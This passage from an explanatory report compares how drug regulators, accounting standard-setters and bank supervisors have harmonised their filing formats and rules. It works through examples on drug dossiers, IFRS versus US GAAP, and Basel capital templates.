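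This should make it much easier to find out what a company has committed to, but it would not make regulators classify changes the same way. The draft the FDA published leaves regional requirements for post-approval changes in force, and it does not allow a company to submit less information in its application because it has identified established conditions.

The revision has also created a temporary version of the problem the CTD was meant to solve. RAPS's *Industry calls for synchronized implementation of ICH M4Q(R2)* (2026) describes comments that the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association of the big drug companies, sent to the FDA in March 2026. PhRMA supported the new structure and asked ICH and the regulators to adopt it at the same time, as far as possible. Otherwise, a company will need one dossier in the new structure for countries that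 have switched and another in the old structure for those that have not. With the tablet press, for example, it would have to describe one change in both files and keep them consistent until the transition ends.

Drugs already on the market make the transition harder. As of March, the new structure was due to apply to new products from June 2027, but it was less clear when older products would have to convert. PhRMA wanted companies to decide whether to convert them. That would spare the industry from reorganising thousands of old files but leave regulators with two structures for decades. Sartorius, which supplies drug manufacturers, pointed out that even the separate files in which suppliers describe their ingredients would need significant changes. PhRMA conceded that ICH may be unable to impose a date, and the slow start of the original CTD suggests that the dates will differ.

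### Reviewing together and relying on one another

Regulators can also reduce their own duplication by sharing the work of assessment. The FDA's cancer centre started Project Orbis in 2019 to do this. Companies submit a cancer drug to the FDA and to some of seven partner agencies (in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom) at about the same time. The agencies discuss the application and coordinate their questions to the company, but each makes its own decision. If a partner receives the application much later, the FDA can still share its completed review, which is closer to reliance in the strict sense.

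The first case was a combination of two drugs, lenvatinib and pembrolizumab, for advanced cancer of the lining of the womb. The FDA, Health Canada and the Australian regulator reviewed it together and approved it on 17 September 2019. The main evidence was a single trial without a comparison group, in which tumours shrank in 38% of 94 patients with the relevant type of cancer. All three regulators required the companies to confirm the benefit later as a condition of approval. The EU, which is not an Orbis partner, approved the combination in late 2021, after a randomised trial with more than 800 patients. Women in the three countries could therefore get the treatment about two years earlier, on weaker evidence. The larger trial later supported the early decision.

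The Access Consortium, made up of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, divides the work further. Its members can split a new drug's dossier so that one agency assesses the manufacturing data (Module 3), another the animal studies (Module 4) and a third the clinical trials (Module 5). They then comment on each other's reports before deciding separately. The common format helps because agencies can divide the modules only if every member has received the same ones. This benefit got little emphasis in 2000.

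Swissmedic says that Orbis and Access encourage companies to apply earlier. That is plausible, but Switzerland belongs to both and its median gap still grew by about five months between the drugs approved in 2024 and those approved in 2025. Orbis covers only cancer drugs, so it could be working well without changing the median for all drugs. In the 2026 study of cancer approvals, Australian decisions that matched the FDA's on every point were no faster, taking a median of 394 days compared with 382 for the others.

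Reliance may be more useful for post-approval changes, where the question is narrower and dozens of smaller agencies examine the same change. Twenty-one national regulators took part in one pilot by the French company Sanofi. An international coalition of regulators has run other pilots, in which agencies including the FDA, EMA and Japan's regulator assess a manufacturing change together. Algorri and colleagues report that such pilots have shortened reviews, but that each has its own entry conditions and requires a separate negotiation. They want regulators and companies to agree on a single framework, because arranging for regulators to rely on each other may now take up much of the time a company saves on the review.

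## 2002–2026: Merging two accounting standards, then accepting both

Drug regulators agreed on a common file format but still judged each file separately. Accounting standard-setters attempted the harder task of making the rules themselves compatible, so that a company could measure its profit once for readers anywhere. The two bodies that write most of the world's accounting rules, one American and one international, began this work in 2002 and partly succeeded. While it was still under way, American regulators began accepting foreign companies' accounts under the international rules, which removed a layer of filing.

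The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organisation in Norwalk, Connecticut, writes US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, enforces them. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). According to World Accounting Report, the EU decided in 2002 that its listed groups must use IFRS from 2005. More than 140 jurisdictions now require IFRS for most listed companies. The IASB has no power over those companies. Each country decides who checks the accounts and how strictly, which matters when economists try to measure what the standards achieved.

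### One cost under two sets of rules

Development spending, the cost of turning research into a product, shows how far the results can differ. Suppose a company spends 100 on developing a new pump and starts selling it at once. US GAAP treats most such spending as a cost in the year it occurs. IFRS requires the company to record it as an asset ("capitalise" it) once the project meets six conditions, including that the product is technically feasible and will probably bring in money. The company then writes the asset off over its useful life. If that is five years, the accounts are as follows.

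| Year | Cost under US GAAP | Cost under IFRS | Extra equity under IFRS at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The total expense is 100 under both standards, but the timing differs. If the company earned 150 in the first year before this cost, its profit that year is 130 under IFRS and 50 under US GAAP (ignoring tax). A company that spends 100 every year reports the same profit under both from the fifth year onwards, but its equity (assets minus debts) stays 200 higher under IFRS for as long as the spending continues.

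A reconciliation is a statement that converts profit and equity from one accounting standard to another. In this example, it would subtract 80 for development from the IFRS profit of 130, giving 50. In the second year it would add 20, so the company has to track the item under both sets of rules until the difference is gone. The SEC began requiring reconciliations from foreign companies listed in the United States in the early 1980s. The best-known reconciliation came from the German carmaker Daimler-Benz, which listed in New York in 1993. For that year it reported a profit of 615 million marks under German rules and a loss of about 1.8 billion under US GAAP.

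The pump example also shows that companies following the same standard can report different numbers, because they have to judge whether a project is technically feasible. Drug companies that use IFRS usually expense their development costs until a regulator approves the drug, because before then they cannot be confident of having anything to sell. Two pump makers with identical projects could both follow IFRS, yet one could report a cost of 100 because it doubted the product while the other reported 20. Someone other than the standard-setter has to check whether the doubt was genuine.

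### The plan from Norwalk

FASB and IASB met at FASB's offices on 18 September 2002 and pledged, in *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002), to use their best efforts to make their existing standards "fully compatible as soon as is practicable" and to coordinate future work to keep them compatible. According to the Journal of Accountancy, people generally took "fully compatible" to mean that a company complying with US GAAP would also comply with IFRS. The two sets of standards would not need to be identical.

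At first the boards looked for differences that one could remove by adopting the other's rule. In 2004 FASB followed the IASB in requiring companies to count employee stock options as an expense, and in 2006 the IASB adopted FASB's approach to reporting on separate lines of business. These changes were fairly quick because one board already had a working rule.

In February 2006 the IASB and FASB revised their plan for merging their standards. IAS Plus' *Updated IASB-FASB convergence agreement* explains that the boards considered it a poor use of resources to remove differences between two standards that both needed significant improvement, and decided to write new common standards instead. They kept a short list of quick fixes, which they aimed to decide on by 2008, and moved the large subjects to joint projects. Research and development was on FASB's part of the short list, but the two boards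 still treat it differently.

Once the boards began writing new standards together, each had to persuade its own companies, auditors and investors to accept something unfamiliar. The 2008 financial crisis made the work more urgent, and in 2009 the G20 leaders asked the boards to finish by June 2011. The boards missed that date. Around the tenth anniversary of the Norwalk Agreement, Joel Osnoss of Deloitte told Compliance Week that the work was taking longer than anyone had hoped, partly because so many board members had changed, including both chairmen. Leslie Seidman, then FASB's chair, pointed to significant progress in making the two kinds of accounts comparable.

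### Revenue, leases and credit losses

The joint standard on revenue, which the boards published in May 2014, is the closest they came to a full merger. It replaced a mix of American rules for particular industries and two international standards with little detail. Under it, a company identifies what it has promised a customer, works out the price, divides the price among the promises and records revenue as it keeps each one.

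A phone company might sell a handset with two years of service for 40 a month, or 960 in all. Sold separately, the handset would cost 300 and the service 900. The handset accounts for a quarter of that 1,200, so the company records a quarter of the 960, or 240, as revenue when it hands over the phone and 30 a month after that. IFRS and US GAAP now both give this result. Under the old American practice, the company would typically have recorded almost nothing for a handset it gave away. Small differences remain between the two standards. For example, both let a company record revenue only if it will "probably" collect the money, but "probably" means more likely than not under IFRS and a distinctly higher chance under US GAAP.

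The boards had less success merging their lease standards. Both wanted to stop companies from keeping most leases off their balance sheets, which let an airline fly a hundred rented aircraft and show no debt for them. The new standards of early 2016 achieved this main aim by putting leases on the balance sheet, but they differ on how to report the yearly cost.

If a company rents a shop for three years at 100 a year and the interest rate is 10%, the three payments are worth about 249 today. IFRS treats the lease as a purchase on credit, so the company writes off 83 a year and also records interest on what it still owes. US GAAP treats an ordinary shop lease as rent.

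| Year | Yearly cost under IFRS | Yearly cost under US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 92 | 100 |

The IASB thought that every lease gives a company something to use and a debt to pay, and that using one method for all leases would make accounts easier to compare. FASB heard from many American companies and investors that renting a shop for three years is unlike buying it, and it preferred to keep a flat yearly cost that users of the accounts already understood. The two methods differ only slightly in total yearly cost, but they differ more in operating profit because IFRS lists the interest below it. The shop lease reduces operating profit by 83 a year under IFRS and by 100 under US GAAP.

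Before 2008, banks could record a loss on a loan only after something had gone wrong, and critics blamed that rule for provisions that were too small and too late. In response, both boards agreed that banks should provide for losses they expect, but they disagreed about how many years of expected losses to count when a loan is first recorded.

Suppose a bank lends 1,000 for five years and expects to lose 5 a year on such loans. Under the IASB's standard of July 2014, it sets aside 5 at the start to cover the next twelve months, and increases the reserve to cover the loan's remaining life only if the borrower's credit risk rises significantly. Under FASB's standard of June 2016, it sets aside about 25 on the first day to cover all five years. The IASB objected to this because the interest rate already pays the bank for expected losses, so a fairly priced loan would appear to lose money as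 soon as it was made. American investors mostly wanted reserves that covered the whole expected loss.

The boards had worked on a joint model in which loans moved between categories as they deteriorated. In 2012 FASB withdrew from it after American respondents complained that it would be hard to understand, apply and audit. Banks would have had to decide when a loan had become risky enough to change category, and the gap between 5 and 25 gives them a reason to decide late. The IASB kept a version of the test for changing category.

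The boards agreed about the problem on all three subjects, and on revenue and leases they also agreed about most of the solution. They diverged where each had a home audience with settled habits and no higher authority could choose between their answers. A later deadline could not have resolved these differences, but an authority over both boards might have.

### The SEC accepts IFRS accounts

On 21 December 2007, while the boards were still working to merge their standards, the SEC published *Acceptance from Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements*, a rule that let foreign companies file IFRS accounts without reconciling them to US GAAP. A foreign private issuer, in the SEC's terms, is a company based abroad that has securities in the American market and passes a test of its ownership and management. The rule covered financial years ending after 15 November 2007, according to Mondaq's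 *SEC Allows Foreign Private Issuers to Use Financial Statements*. A company whose year ended that December could therefore leave the reconciliation out of its next annual report.

The SEC waived reconciliation only if the accounts followed IFRS as the IASB issued them, the company stated this explicitly and without reservation, and the auditor gave an opinion on whether the accounts complied. A company reporting under any other foreign standard, such as its own country's older rules, still had to reconcile.

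The first condition targeted national versions of IFRS. When the EU adopted IFRS, it left out part of a standard on financial instruments, which gave banks more freedom in accounting for contracts that protect them against changes in interest rates. Accounts using the EU's version did not qualify, but the vast majority of European companies complied with the IASB's version anyway, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Adopts Rules Eliminating US GAAP Reconciliation for IFRS Financial Statements*. The SEC gave the few that had used the EU's exception two more years, according to Mondaq's *Countdown to the Elimination of US GAAP Reconciliation Requirements*. During that time they could reconcile their accounts to the IASB's IFRS, which was much less work than converting everything to US GAAP.

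This was equivalence, which New York and Illinois have since written into their AI laws for a future federal statute. The SEC's acceptance extended only to the IASB's rules themselves. The agency kept its power to question a foreign company about how it had applied them and to punish it for misleading investors, and it did not commit to relying on the conclusions of the company's home regulator.

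The EU responded in December 2008 by declaring US GAAP equivalent to IFRS for American companies listed in Europe. A company could then use one set of accounts in both markets, even though its treatment of development costs, leases and, later, loan losses followed rules that the other market did not use. Investors who wanted to compare a German carmaker with an American one had to adjust the figures themselves.

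### Why American companies did not switch

Accepting IFRS from foreign companies raised the question of why American companies could not use them. In 2008 the SEC proposed a timetable that might have made IFRS compulsory for American companies from 2014. It then asked its staff to study the consequences, and they delivered a final report in July 2012.

The staff's report made no recommendation and mostly listed obstacles. Few people in the American markets supported adopting IFRS outright. Loan contracts, state laws and regulators' rules referred to US GAAP by name and would have needed rewriting. American companies may value their inventory for tax purposes as though they sold the newest items first, which lowers taxable profit when prices rise, but only if they use the same method in their published accounts. IFRS did not allow that method, so a switch would have brought many companies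 a tax bill unless Congress changed the law.

The staff also doubted the IASB's independence. Its parent body, the IFRS Foundation, had failed to raise the share of its budget it had assigned to the United States, and still depended partly on the large accounting firms. A regulator would hesitate to hand its rule-making to an organisation funded this way. The same concern arose again thirteen years later.

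The SEC staff were also concerned about how companies applied IFRS. In 2011 they had read the accounts that 183 large companies from 22 countries prepared under the standards. Most appeared to comply, but they applied the standards differently enough to make comparison difficult, and many did not explain their policies clearly. Some of the differences came from choices that IFRS allow, and some from companies keeping habits from their old national rules. The SEC never voted to adopt IFRS for American companies, and the idea faded after the report.

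### What happened when reconciliation ended

Economists could study the end of reconciliation as a natural experiment because it affected some companies and left similar ones alone. If the reconciliation statements had contained information that investors could not easily find elsewhere, shares in the companies that stopped publishing them should have become harder or riskier to trade.

*Does Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP Have Capital Market Consequences?* (Kim, Li and Li, 2012) compared foreign companies listed in the United States that could drop the reconciliation with others that the change did not affect, before and after 2007. It found no evidence that shares became less liquid (harder to trade quickly without moving the price) or that investors with private information traded more. It also found no significant effect on the cost of raising equity,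 the quality of analysts' forecasts or the holdings of institutional investors.

A finding of no effect is hard to interpret because the change took effect just as the financial crisis began, when share prices and trading costs were swinging so widely that a small loss of information could have gone undetected. Still, there are good reasons to think the loss was small. Foreign companies then had six months after the end of the year to file their annual report with the SEC, so investors often saw the reconciliation long after they had seen the profit figure reported at home. By 2007, the two sets of standards were also closer than the German and American rules had been in Daimler's time. And the SEC kept reviewing these companies' accounts after it dropped the reconciliation requirement, so enforcement stayed the same.

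### Did IFRS or stricter enforcement help investors?

The larger experiment came around 2005, when much of the world adopted IFRS. The main early study is *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World*, by Holger Daske, Luzi Hail, Christian Leuz and Rodrigo Verdi. It covers 26 countries and, according to Leuz's *Economic Consequences of IFRS Reporting* (2008), more than 3,100 companies that had to switch. All the listed companies in a country usually switch together, which leaves no obvious comparison group at home. The study therefore uses companies in countries without IFRS as a benchmark. It also uses slight differences in when companies switched, which arise because their financial years end in different months.

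On average, liquidity rose by roughly 3 to 6% around the switch. Companies' cost of capital fell and their market values rose, but only when the economists allowed for investors reacting before the official date. The gains appeared only in countries where legal enforcement was strong and companies had reasons to be open with investors. Companies that had adopted IFRS voluntarily years earlier also gained when the rules became compulsory, though their own accounting hardly changed, which better standards alone would not explain. The economists warned against crediting the gains solely, or even mainly, to IFRS, since many countries had tightened enforcement at about the same time.

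In *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) tried to separate the effects of adopting IFRS from those of changes in enforcement. They asked securities regulators, partners at the accounting firm PwC and academics whether and when each of 56 countries had substantially changed its enforcement of financial reporting between 2001 and 2009. Substantial changes included creating a new supervisory agency or starting to select accounts for review without waiting for a complaint. Five countries made such a change when they switched to IFRS: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom.

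The outcome was again liquidity, measured mainly by the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell a share. Dealers widen the gap when they fear that the other side of a trade knows more than they do, so better accounts should narrow it. Spreads also respond within weeks, which made it possible to compare companies whose first IFRS accounts came out in different quarters and to remove the effects of anything happening to all companies in the same group of countries at the time.

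Liquidity rose by 18 to 23% in the five countries. Christensen and colleagues estimated that companies there saved an average of $0.35 million to $1.5 million each a year in trading costs, although the median was far lower, at $0.11 million to $0.29 million. Other EU countries showed no consistent gain. Outside the EU, the estimated effects for countries that adopted IFRS were generally close to zero, even in those with high-quality regulation, and the estimates were precise enough to make a sizeable effect unlikely.

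That last comparison indicates that the five countries' gains were not simply the result of good institutions that would have enforced any standard well. Other well-governed countries gained much less from IFRS, or nothing, and comparing well and badly governed countries did not reproduce the difference between those that changed enforcement and those that did not.

Other cases pull the two changes further apart:

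| Case | Change in standards | Change in enforcement | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five European countries | Yes | Yes, at the same time | Rose by 18–23% |
| Other countries adopting IFRS | Yes | None at the time | Little or no consistent gain |
| Companies in the five countries already using IFRS | Little or none | Yes | Rose |
| Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey | Earlier | Yes, later | Rose around the enforcement change |
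| Japan, 2005 | None | Yes | Rose |

Christensen and colleagues concluded that the switch to IFRS was unlikely to be the main driver of the gains, or even an important one. They cautioned that countries that tightened enforcement may have changed other things too, such as the regulation of auditors, and that their study used a single yes-or-no variable for very different reforms. They also accepted that enforcement might need good standards to work.

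Mary Barth and Doron Israeli gave the best reply, which builds on that last possibility. In *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement* (2013), a discussion published alongside the study in the same journal, they read the results as evidence that both IFRS and enforcement improve liquidity, and that the largest gains come when a country changes both at once. The table gives this reading some support, since in every row with a gain except Japan's, companies were using IFRS by the time enforcement tightened. An inspector can hold a company to more with a clear and demanding rulebook than with a vague one, so IFRS and enforcement may well strengthen each other's effect. Christensen and colleagues conceded that they could not test for this, because the test would require countries to have adopted each reform independently of the other.

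The reply is convincing that IFRS and tighter enforcement helped in combination, but less convincing that IFRS helped alone. If it did, well-run countries that adopted IFRS without changing enforcement should have seen some benefit, but the estimates for those countries are small or near zero. Japan is the only case of tighter enforcement without IFRS, and one country is thin evidence, especially as it already had well-developed standards of its own. A country that tightened enforcement while keeping weak standards would settle the matter, but the study has no such case.

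Neither side measured the burden on companies. Liquidity measures a benefit to investors, but a group with subsidiaries in twelve European countries may have saved considerable work by keeping its accounts under one set of rules, even if its shares became no easier to trade. The dispute therefore affects the argument that common standards make filings more trustworthy, but not the argument that they reduce duplicate work. On this evidence, common standards make filings more trustworthy only if someone checks the filings.

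### The threat to bring reconciliation back

The SEC's 2007 decision still stands, but on 10 September 2025 the agency's chair, Paul Atkins, told an OECD meeting in Paris that the SEC might have to review it, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies Use of Global Accounting Standards*. In 2021 the IFRS Foundation had set up a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), to write standards for reporting on climate and similar matters. Atkins feared that it would draw funds and attention away from the foundation's accounting board, the IASB. If the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", he said, one of the premises of the 2007 decision might no longer hold.

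Atkins had a claim to know the premises, since he was an SEC commissioner in 2007 and backed the change, according to ESG Today's *SEC Chair Warns IFRS Foundation Over Support for International Sustainability Standards Board*. His remarks were also political. He wanted the IASB to concentrate on financial reporting and warned against using its standards as a "backdoor" for political or social agendas, as quoted in Romanek's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support*. The Trump administration was then removing its predecessor's policies on environmental and social reporting. Still, the funding problem was real. FASB is funded mainly by a compulsory fee that American law imposes on listed companies, whereas the IFRS Foundation has to ask for contributions. In November 2025, the IFRS Foundation's *Trustees discuss strategic priorities transformation programme* reported that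 just over a quarter of the jurisdictions requiring IFRS help pay for the IASB.

The foundation has since tried to fix this. In August 2026 its trustees approved a five-year operating and financing plan for both boards, according to IFRS Foundation's *Trustees announce five year plan* (2026). The plan is meant to widen the IASB's sources of money and find stable funding for the ISSB. BDO's *IFRS Foundation Trustees announce five-year plan* reports that the trustees also proposed cutting each board to ten members from 2028. The trustees want the countries that use the standards to pay a fair share but cannot compel them to, so the plan falls short of the stable funding Atkins asked for.

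The SEC does not appear to have opened the review that Atkins described. Mondaq's *SEC Delivers On Promise Of Reforms* notes that the agency's large reform proposals of May 2026 dealt with American companies and would not change the rules for foreign ones. A separate project could still bring some foreign companies back under US GAAP. In June 2025 the SEC asked for comments on who should count as a foreign private issuer, and Mondaq's *Recent SEC Updates Affecting Foreign Private Issuers* reports that the agency's 2026 agenda gave October 2026 as the expected date for a proposal.

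Narrowing the definition of a foreign private issuer could also affect accounting, because the 2007 rule applies only to companies that meet it. A Chinese technology company registered in the Cayman Islands, whose shares trade almost entirely in New York, might lose that status. It would then have to file as an American company does and prepare its accounts fully under US GAAP, a heavier requirement than the old reconciliation, even though the SEC had not changed its decision on IFRS.

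## 1988–2026: Bank capital reports with common templates and different numbers

Bank capital rules leave the largest banks far more to judge than the pump maker in the previous section, whose reported profit depended on whether it judged its product feasible. Since Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, a bank with its supervisor's permission can estimate how risky its own loans are, and the capital it needs depends on that estimate. Banks publish the results in common templates, so readers can easily see when two banks disagree, though it is hard to tell which one is right.

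### Accords that bind no one

The agreements come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set it up at the end of 1974 after the failure of Herstatt, a West German bank, shook currency markets. The committee has 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish supervisor KNF.

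The Basel Committee cannot order a country or a bank to do anything. Under its charter, its decisions "do not have legal force" and it relies on its members' commitments. An accord reaches banks only when each country writes it into its own rules. In the EU, the Parliament and the member governments must pass a law. In the United States, three agencies issue a joint rule after public comment. The text can change at each step. Countries still largely follow the accords, and *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, a legal study, notes that even countries outside the Committee widely adopt them.

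### The ratio and its denominator

Banks lend mostly other people's money. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to shareholders, plus some long-term debt that takes losses before depositors do. The Basel Committee's first accord, in 1988, required capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's assets each multiplied by a factor for its risk. A company loan had a weight of 100%, a home mortgage 50% and a rich country's government bond zero.

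Suppose two banks have the same 100 of loans to companies and the same capital of 10. The first has risk-weighted assets of 100, so it reports a capital ratio of 10%. The second uses its own model, which puts its risk-weighted assets at 80, so it reports 12.5%. The second bank could pay 2 of its capital to shareholders and still report 10%, with less capital than the first to absorb the same losses.

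The Committee allowed this partly because the 1988 accord required as much capital for a loan to a solid multinational as for a loan to a struggling builder, although the builder paid more interest. Banks could raise their returns by selling the safe loans and keeping the risky ones. By the late 1990s the largest banks were also measuring their own credit risk in more detail than any supervisor could. Basel II used those measurements and encouraged banks to improve them, since better measurement could lower their capital requirements. Because a bank gains from underestimating its risks, supervisors had to approve each model.

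Banks do not design the whole calculation. The accord fixes a formula, and the bank supplies the inputs, mainly the probability that a borrower defaults within a year and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. In simplified form:

capital per unit lent = loss share × (default probability in a very bad year − normal default probability) × maturity adjustment

The "very bad year" is one that should come only once in a thousand years. For a large company with a normal default probability of 1%, the formula gives a bad-year probability of about 14%. Capital covers the 13-point difference. If the bank expects to lose 45% of the loan on default, the capital is 45% × 13%, or about 5.9%, which the adjustment for a loan of two and a half years raises to 7.4%, equivalent to a risk weight of 92%. A bank that uses the same inputs but expects to lose only 25% needs 4.1% and gets a risk weight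 of 51%. Because the formula is proportional to the loss share, any difference in that estimate changes the capital requirement by the same proportion.

### What the public templates fix

Basel II had three pillars, which covered minimum capital, review by supervisors, and public disclosure. Pillar 3, on disclosure, was supposed to let investors judge banks' risks and charge careless banks more for funding. At first, banks had a lot of freedom over layout, and outsiders struggled to compare them. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reviewed 28 studies of risk-weighted assets by 21 organisations. It found that private analysts often lacked detailed figures because banks did not have to publish them or published them inconsistently.

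In 2015 the Committee replaced much of this freedom with templates that have fixed rows and columns, and it added more templates in 2018. Four of them show how the format works.

| Template | Rows | Main columns | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | Each type of risk, divided by method of calculation | Risk-weighted assets now and last quarter; capital required | Quarterly |
| Loans under a bank's own model | Bands of default probability for each type of borrower | Amount lent, average default probability, average loss share, risk-weighted assets | Half-yearly |
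| Check on past estimates | Types of borrower, by band | Estimated default probability; defaults that occurred | Yearly |
| Own models against standard method | Each type of risk | Risk-weighted assets as reported; what the standard method would give | Quarterly |

A bank may leave out a row that does not apply to it, but it cannot renumber the others. Both banks in the loan example would put the large company in the 0.75% to 2.5% band. An analyst could see that their default estimates match and that the whole gap between 92% and 51% comes from the loss share.

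The template does not show whether the second bank holds better collateral or is too optimistic. The yearly check on past estimates helps with credit cards and small loans, where thousands of borrowers default every year, but it is much less useful for large companies and governments. A bank with 200 such borrowers, each with a default probability of 0.1%, should see one default every five years on average, so a decade without any would be weak evidence that its model is right. The templates also differ between countries, because the United States kept an older set of disclosure tables when the EU adopted the 2015 versions.

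### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

The Committee's 2013 study avoided the problem by giving 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank reported its default probability for every borrower on the list to which it had a real exposure and, if its approach allowed it to estimate them, its loss shares. Requiring a real exposure meant that the bank was reporting estimates it used to calculate its capital. For most of the list, the loan was hypothetical, unsecured and senior, so differences in collateral could not explain differences in the estimates.

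The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' loss shares spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Many banks gave nearly every borrower of one type the same loss share, and that figure differed from bank to bank. They had little data because governments and big banks rarely default. Some banks also gave borrowers from their own region lower default probabilities.

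To show how these differences affected capital ratios, the study calculated how a 10% ratio would change if each bank used the median risk weights of the whole group. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio moved by less than one percentage point. At the extremes it moved by 1.5 to 2 points, up or down. Two banks that both reported 10% could therefore have had ratios near 8% and 12% under the median risk weights.

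These figures are rough because the companies on the list made up less than 10% of the participating banks' corporate lending on average, and the calculation assumes that a bank deviates just as much on the rest. The true risk of the loans is also unknown, so an outlier bank's estimates are not necessarily wrong. When supervisors visited 12 of the banks, they found that some outliers had rated very large companies using estimates from their medium-sized customers, which presumably made the large companies look too risky.

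In the same study's data on real balance sheets, the average risk weight ranged from 11% to 62% across 67 banks under Basel II. Differences in what banks held explained up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights in the Committee's wider data. Basel II was designed to produce such differences, since a bank full of mortgages should need less capital than one full of loans to start-ups. The remaining quarter or more came from the practices of banks and supervisors. The Committee wanted to keep some of this variation, because banks that measure risk identically may all sell the same assets at the same moment, but it considered the spread large enough to justify fixed templates, supervisory benchmarks and possibly minimum values for the banks' estimates.

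### The European results of 2026

The European Banking Authority, an EU agency that drafts detailed rules for banks and their supervisors, now runs comparisons every year. Its latest credit exercise, EBA (2026), covers 99 banks with approved models and mostly compares their real portfolios. Among 40 banks that reported throughout, the range containing nearly all average default probabilities for companies narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The range for the middle half of the banks hardly changed, so the narrowing came from the outliers. Estimates of loss shares show no clear trend.

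Some of the remaining differences arise because banks lend to different customers. To see how much, the EBA grouped banks by the defaults they had suffered over ten years. Banks with more defaults reported higher default probabilities on average, but the groups overlapped widely. The value of the collateral explained only 15% of the variance in loss shares on company loans, although some of the rest may reflect how well each country's courts recover debts.

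Supervisors judged about half of the estimates adequate. In several types of lending, they found 10 to 13% of estimates unjustifiably low, while the share they found unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. This difference would be consistent with banks slightly favoring low estimates, though supervisors may also look harder for them. The EU has been repairing these models since 2016 and planned to finish by January 2022, but some banks were still waiting for approval of their new models in late 2025.

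The closest European counterpart to the 2013 test concerns trading. In the EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), banks calculated the capital needed for the same imaginary portfolios of shares, bonds and other instruments. They used a standardised method that leaves them almost no choice, so in theory their answers should have been nearly identical. The EBA measures the spread by dividing the gap between the upper and lower quartiles by their sum. If a quarter of the banks reported 92 or below and a quarter reported 108 or above, the spread would be 8%.

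The average spread was 16% in 2022, 13% in 2023, 11% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The EBA attributes the decline to better data and better implementation of the method. Some of the remaining spread came from clerical matters, such as banks putting an instrument in the wrong category or interpreting an instruction on reporting currency risk differently. When banks ran a separate check on the arithmetic alone, the spread was zero for most portfolios, but only about a quarter of the banks required to take part did so.

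In the same year, the spread in results from banks' own trading models was historically low for the main measure of daily losses, according to the summary in EBA (2026), which covers 43 banks in 13 countries. The spread was higher for measures of losses in a crisis and from sudden defaults, for which there is less data.

Using the same formula therefore did not ensure that banks got the same answer. Their numbers came closer together after several rounds in which they all ran calculations on the same portfolios and supervisors followed up on unusual results. The template could not have done this alone, because a misclassified bond fits the format as well as a correctly classified one.

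### Limits on models, and a floor

In December 2017 the Committee completed Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, with rules that restrict banks' models. For loans to large companies and other banks, where the 2013 study had found little data, banks can no longer estimate the share of a loan they would lose in a default. They still estimate the probability of default, but the accord sets the loss share. It also sets minimum values for other estimates. The EBA's latest figures show that, as a result, lending under this intermediate approach rose sharply from the start of 2025. EU banks now use internal models for less than half of their lending.

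The output floor is a backstop to these limits. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the standardised method. It must use either the model total or 72.5% of the standardised total, whichever is higher. In the earlier example, the standardised method gave 100, so the floor is 72.5. The bank whose model gave 80 can keep its 12.5% ratio. A bank whose model gave 60 would have reported 10 over 60, or 16.7%, without the floor, but must use 72.5 and report 13.8%.

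The floor applies to the bank's total, so a bank can still give one group of loans a very low weight if its other weights are high enough. This limits the largest gaps between banks without making their estimates for a given borrower agree. If the bank at 60 really does hold unusually safe mortgages, the floor makes it hold more capital than its risk justifies and gives it some of the old incentive to swap them for riskier loans. European countries with large mortgage banks wanted a lower percentage for this reason. The biggest American banks have been under a stricter rule for years. Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* explains that they calculate capital under two methods and apply the higher result, which amounts to a floor of 100% of the American standard method.

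Since 2012, the Committee has also had teams of officials from other member countries compare a jurisdiction's published rules with the Basel text and give it one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant. In December 2014 the teams graded the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant". One reason for the EU's grade was that its banks need no capital against the risk that a derivative with an ordinary company loses value because the company's credit has worsened.

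Some countries correct their rules while a review is still under way, as Switzerland did in 2013. The EU, however, kept its exemption for derivatives when it rewrote its rules in 2024. A bad grade has no consequence except publicity. Reviewers grade the text of the rules, so a country can score well even if its banks' models produce odd numbers. The Committee therefore ran the comparison of borrowers separately.

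### Separate returns for supervisors

The Pillar 3 templates cover what banks tell the public. Supervisors get far more detailed returns, which each jurisdiction still designs for itself. In the EU the main capital return is COREP, short for common reporting, and 2,749 institutions filed it in June 2025. American banks file a quarterly Call Report, and the groups that own them file a consolidated return called the FR Y-9C.

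| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the forms | The EBA drafts them and the European Commission makes them law | The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies |
| Accounts behind the numbers | IFRS for most large groups | US GAAP |
| Home loan in default, where banks use their own models | After 90 days of missed payments | After 180 days |
| Individual banks' returns | Mostly confidential | Mostly public |

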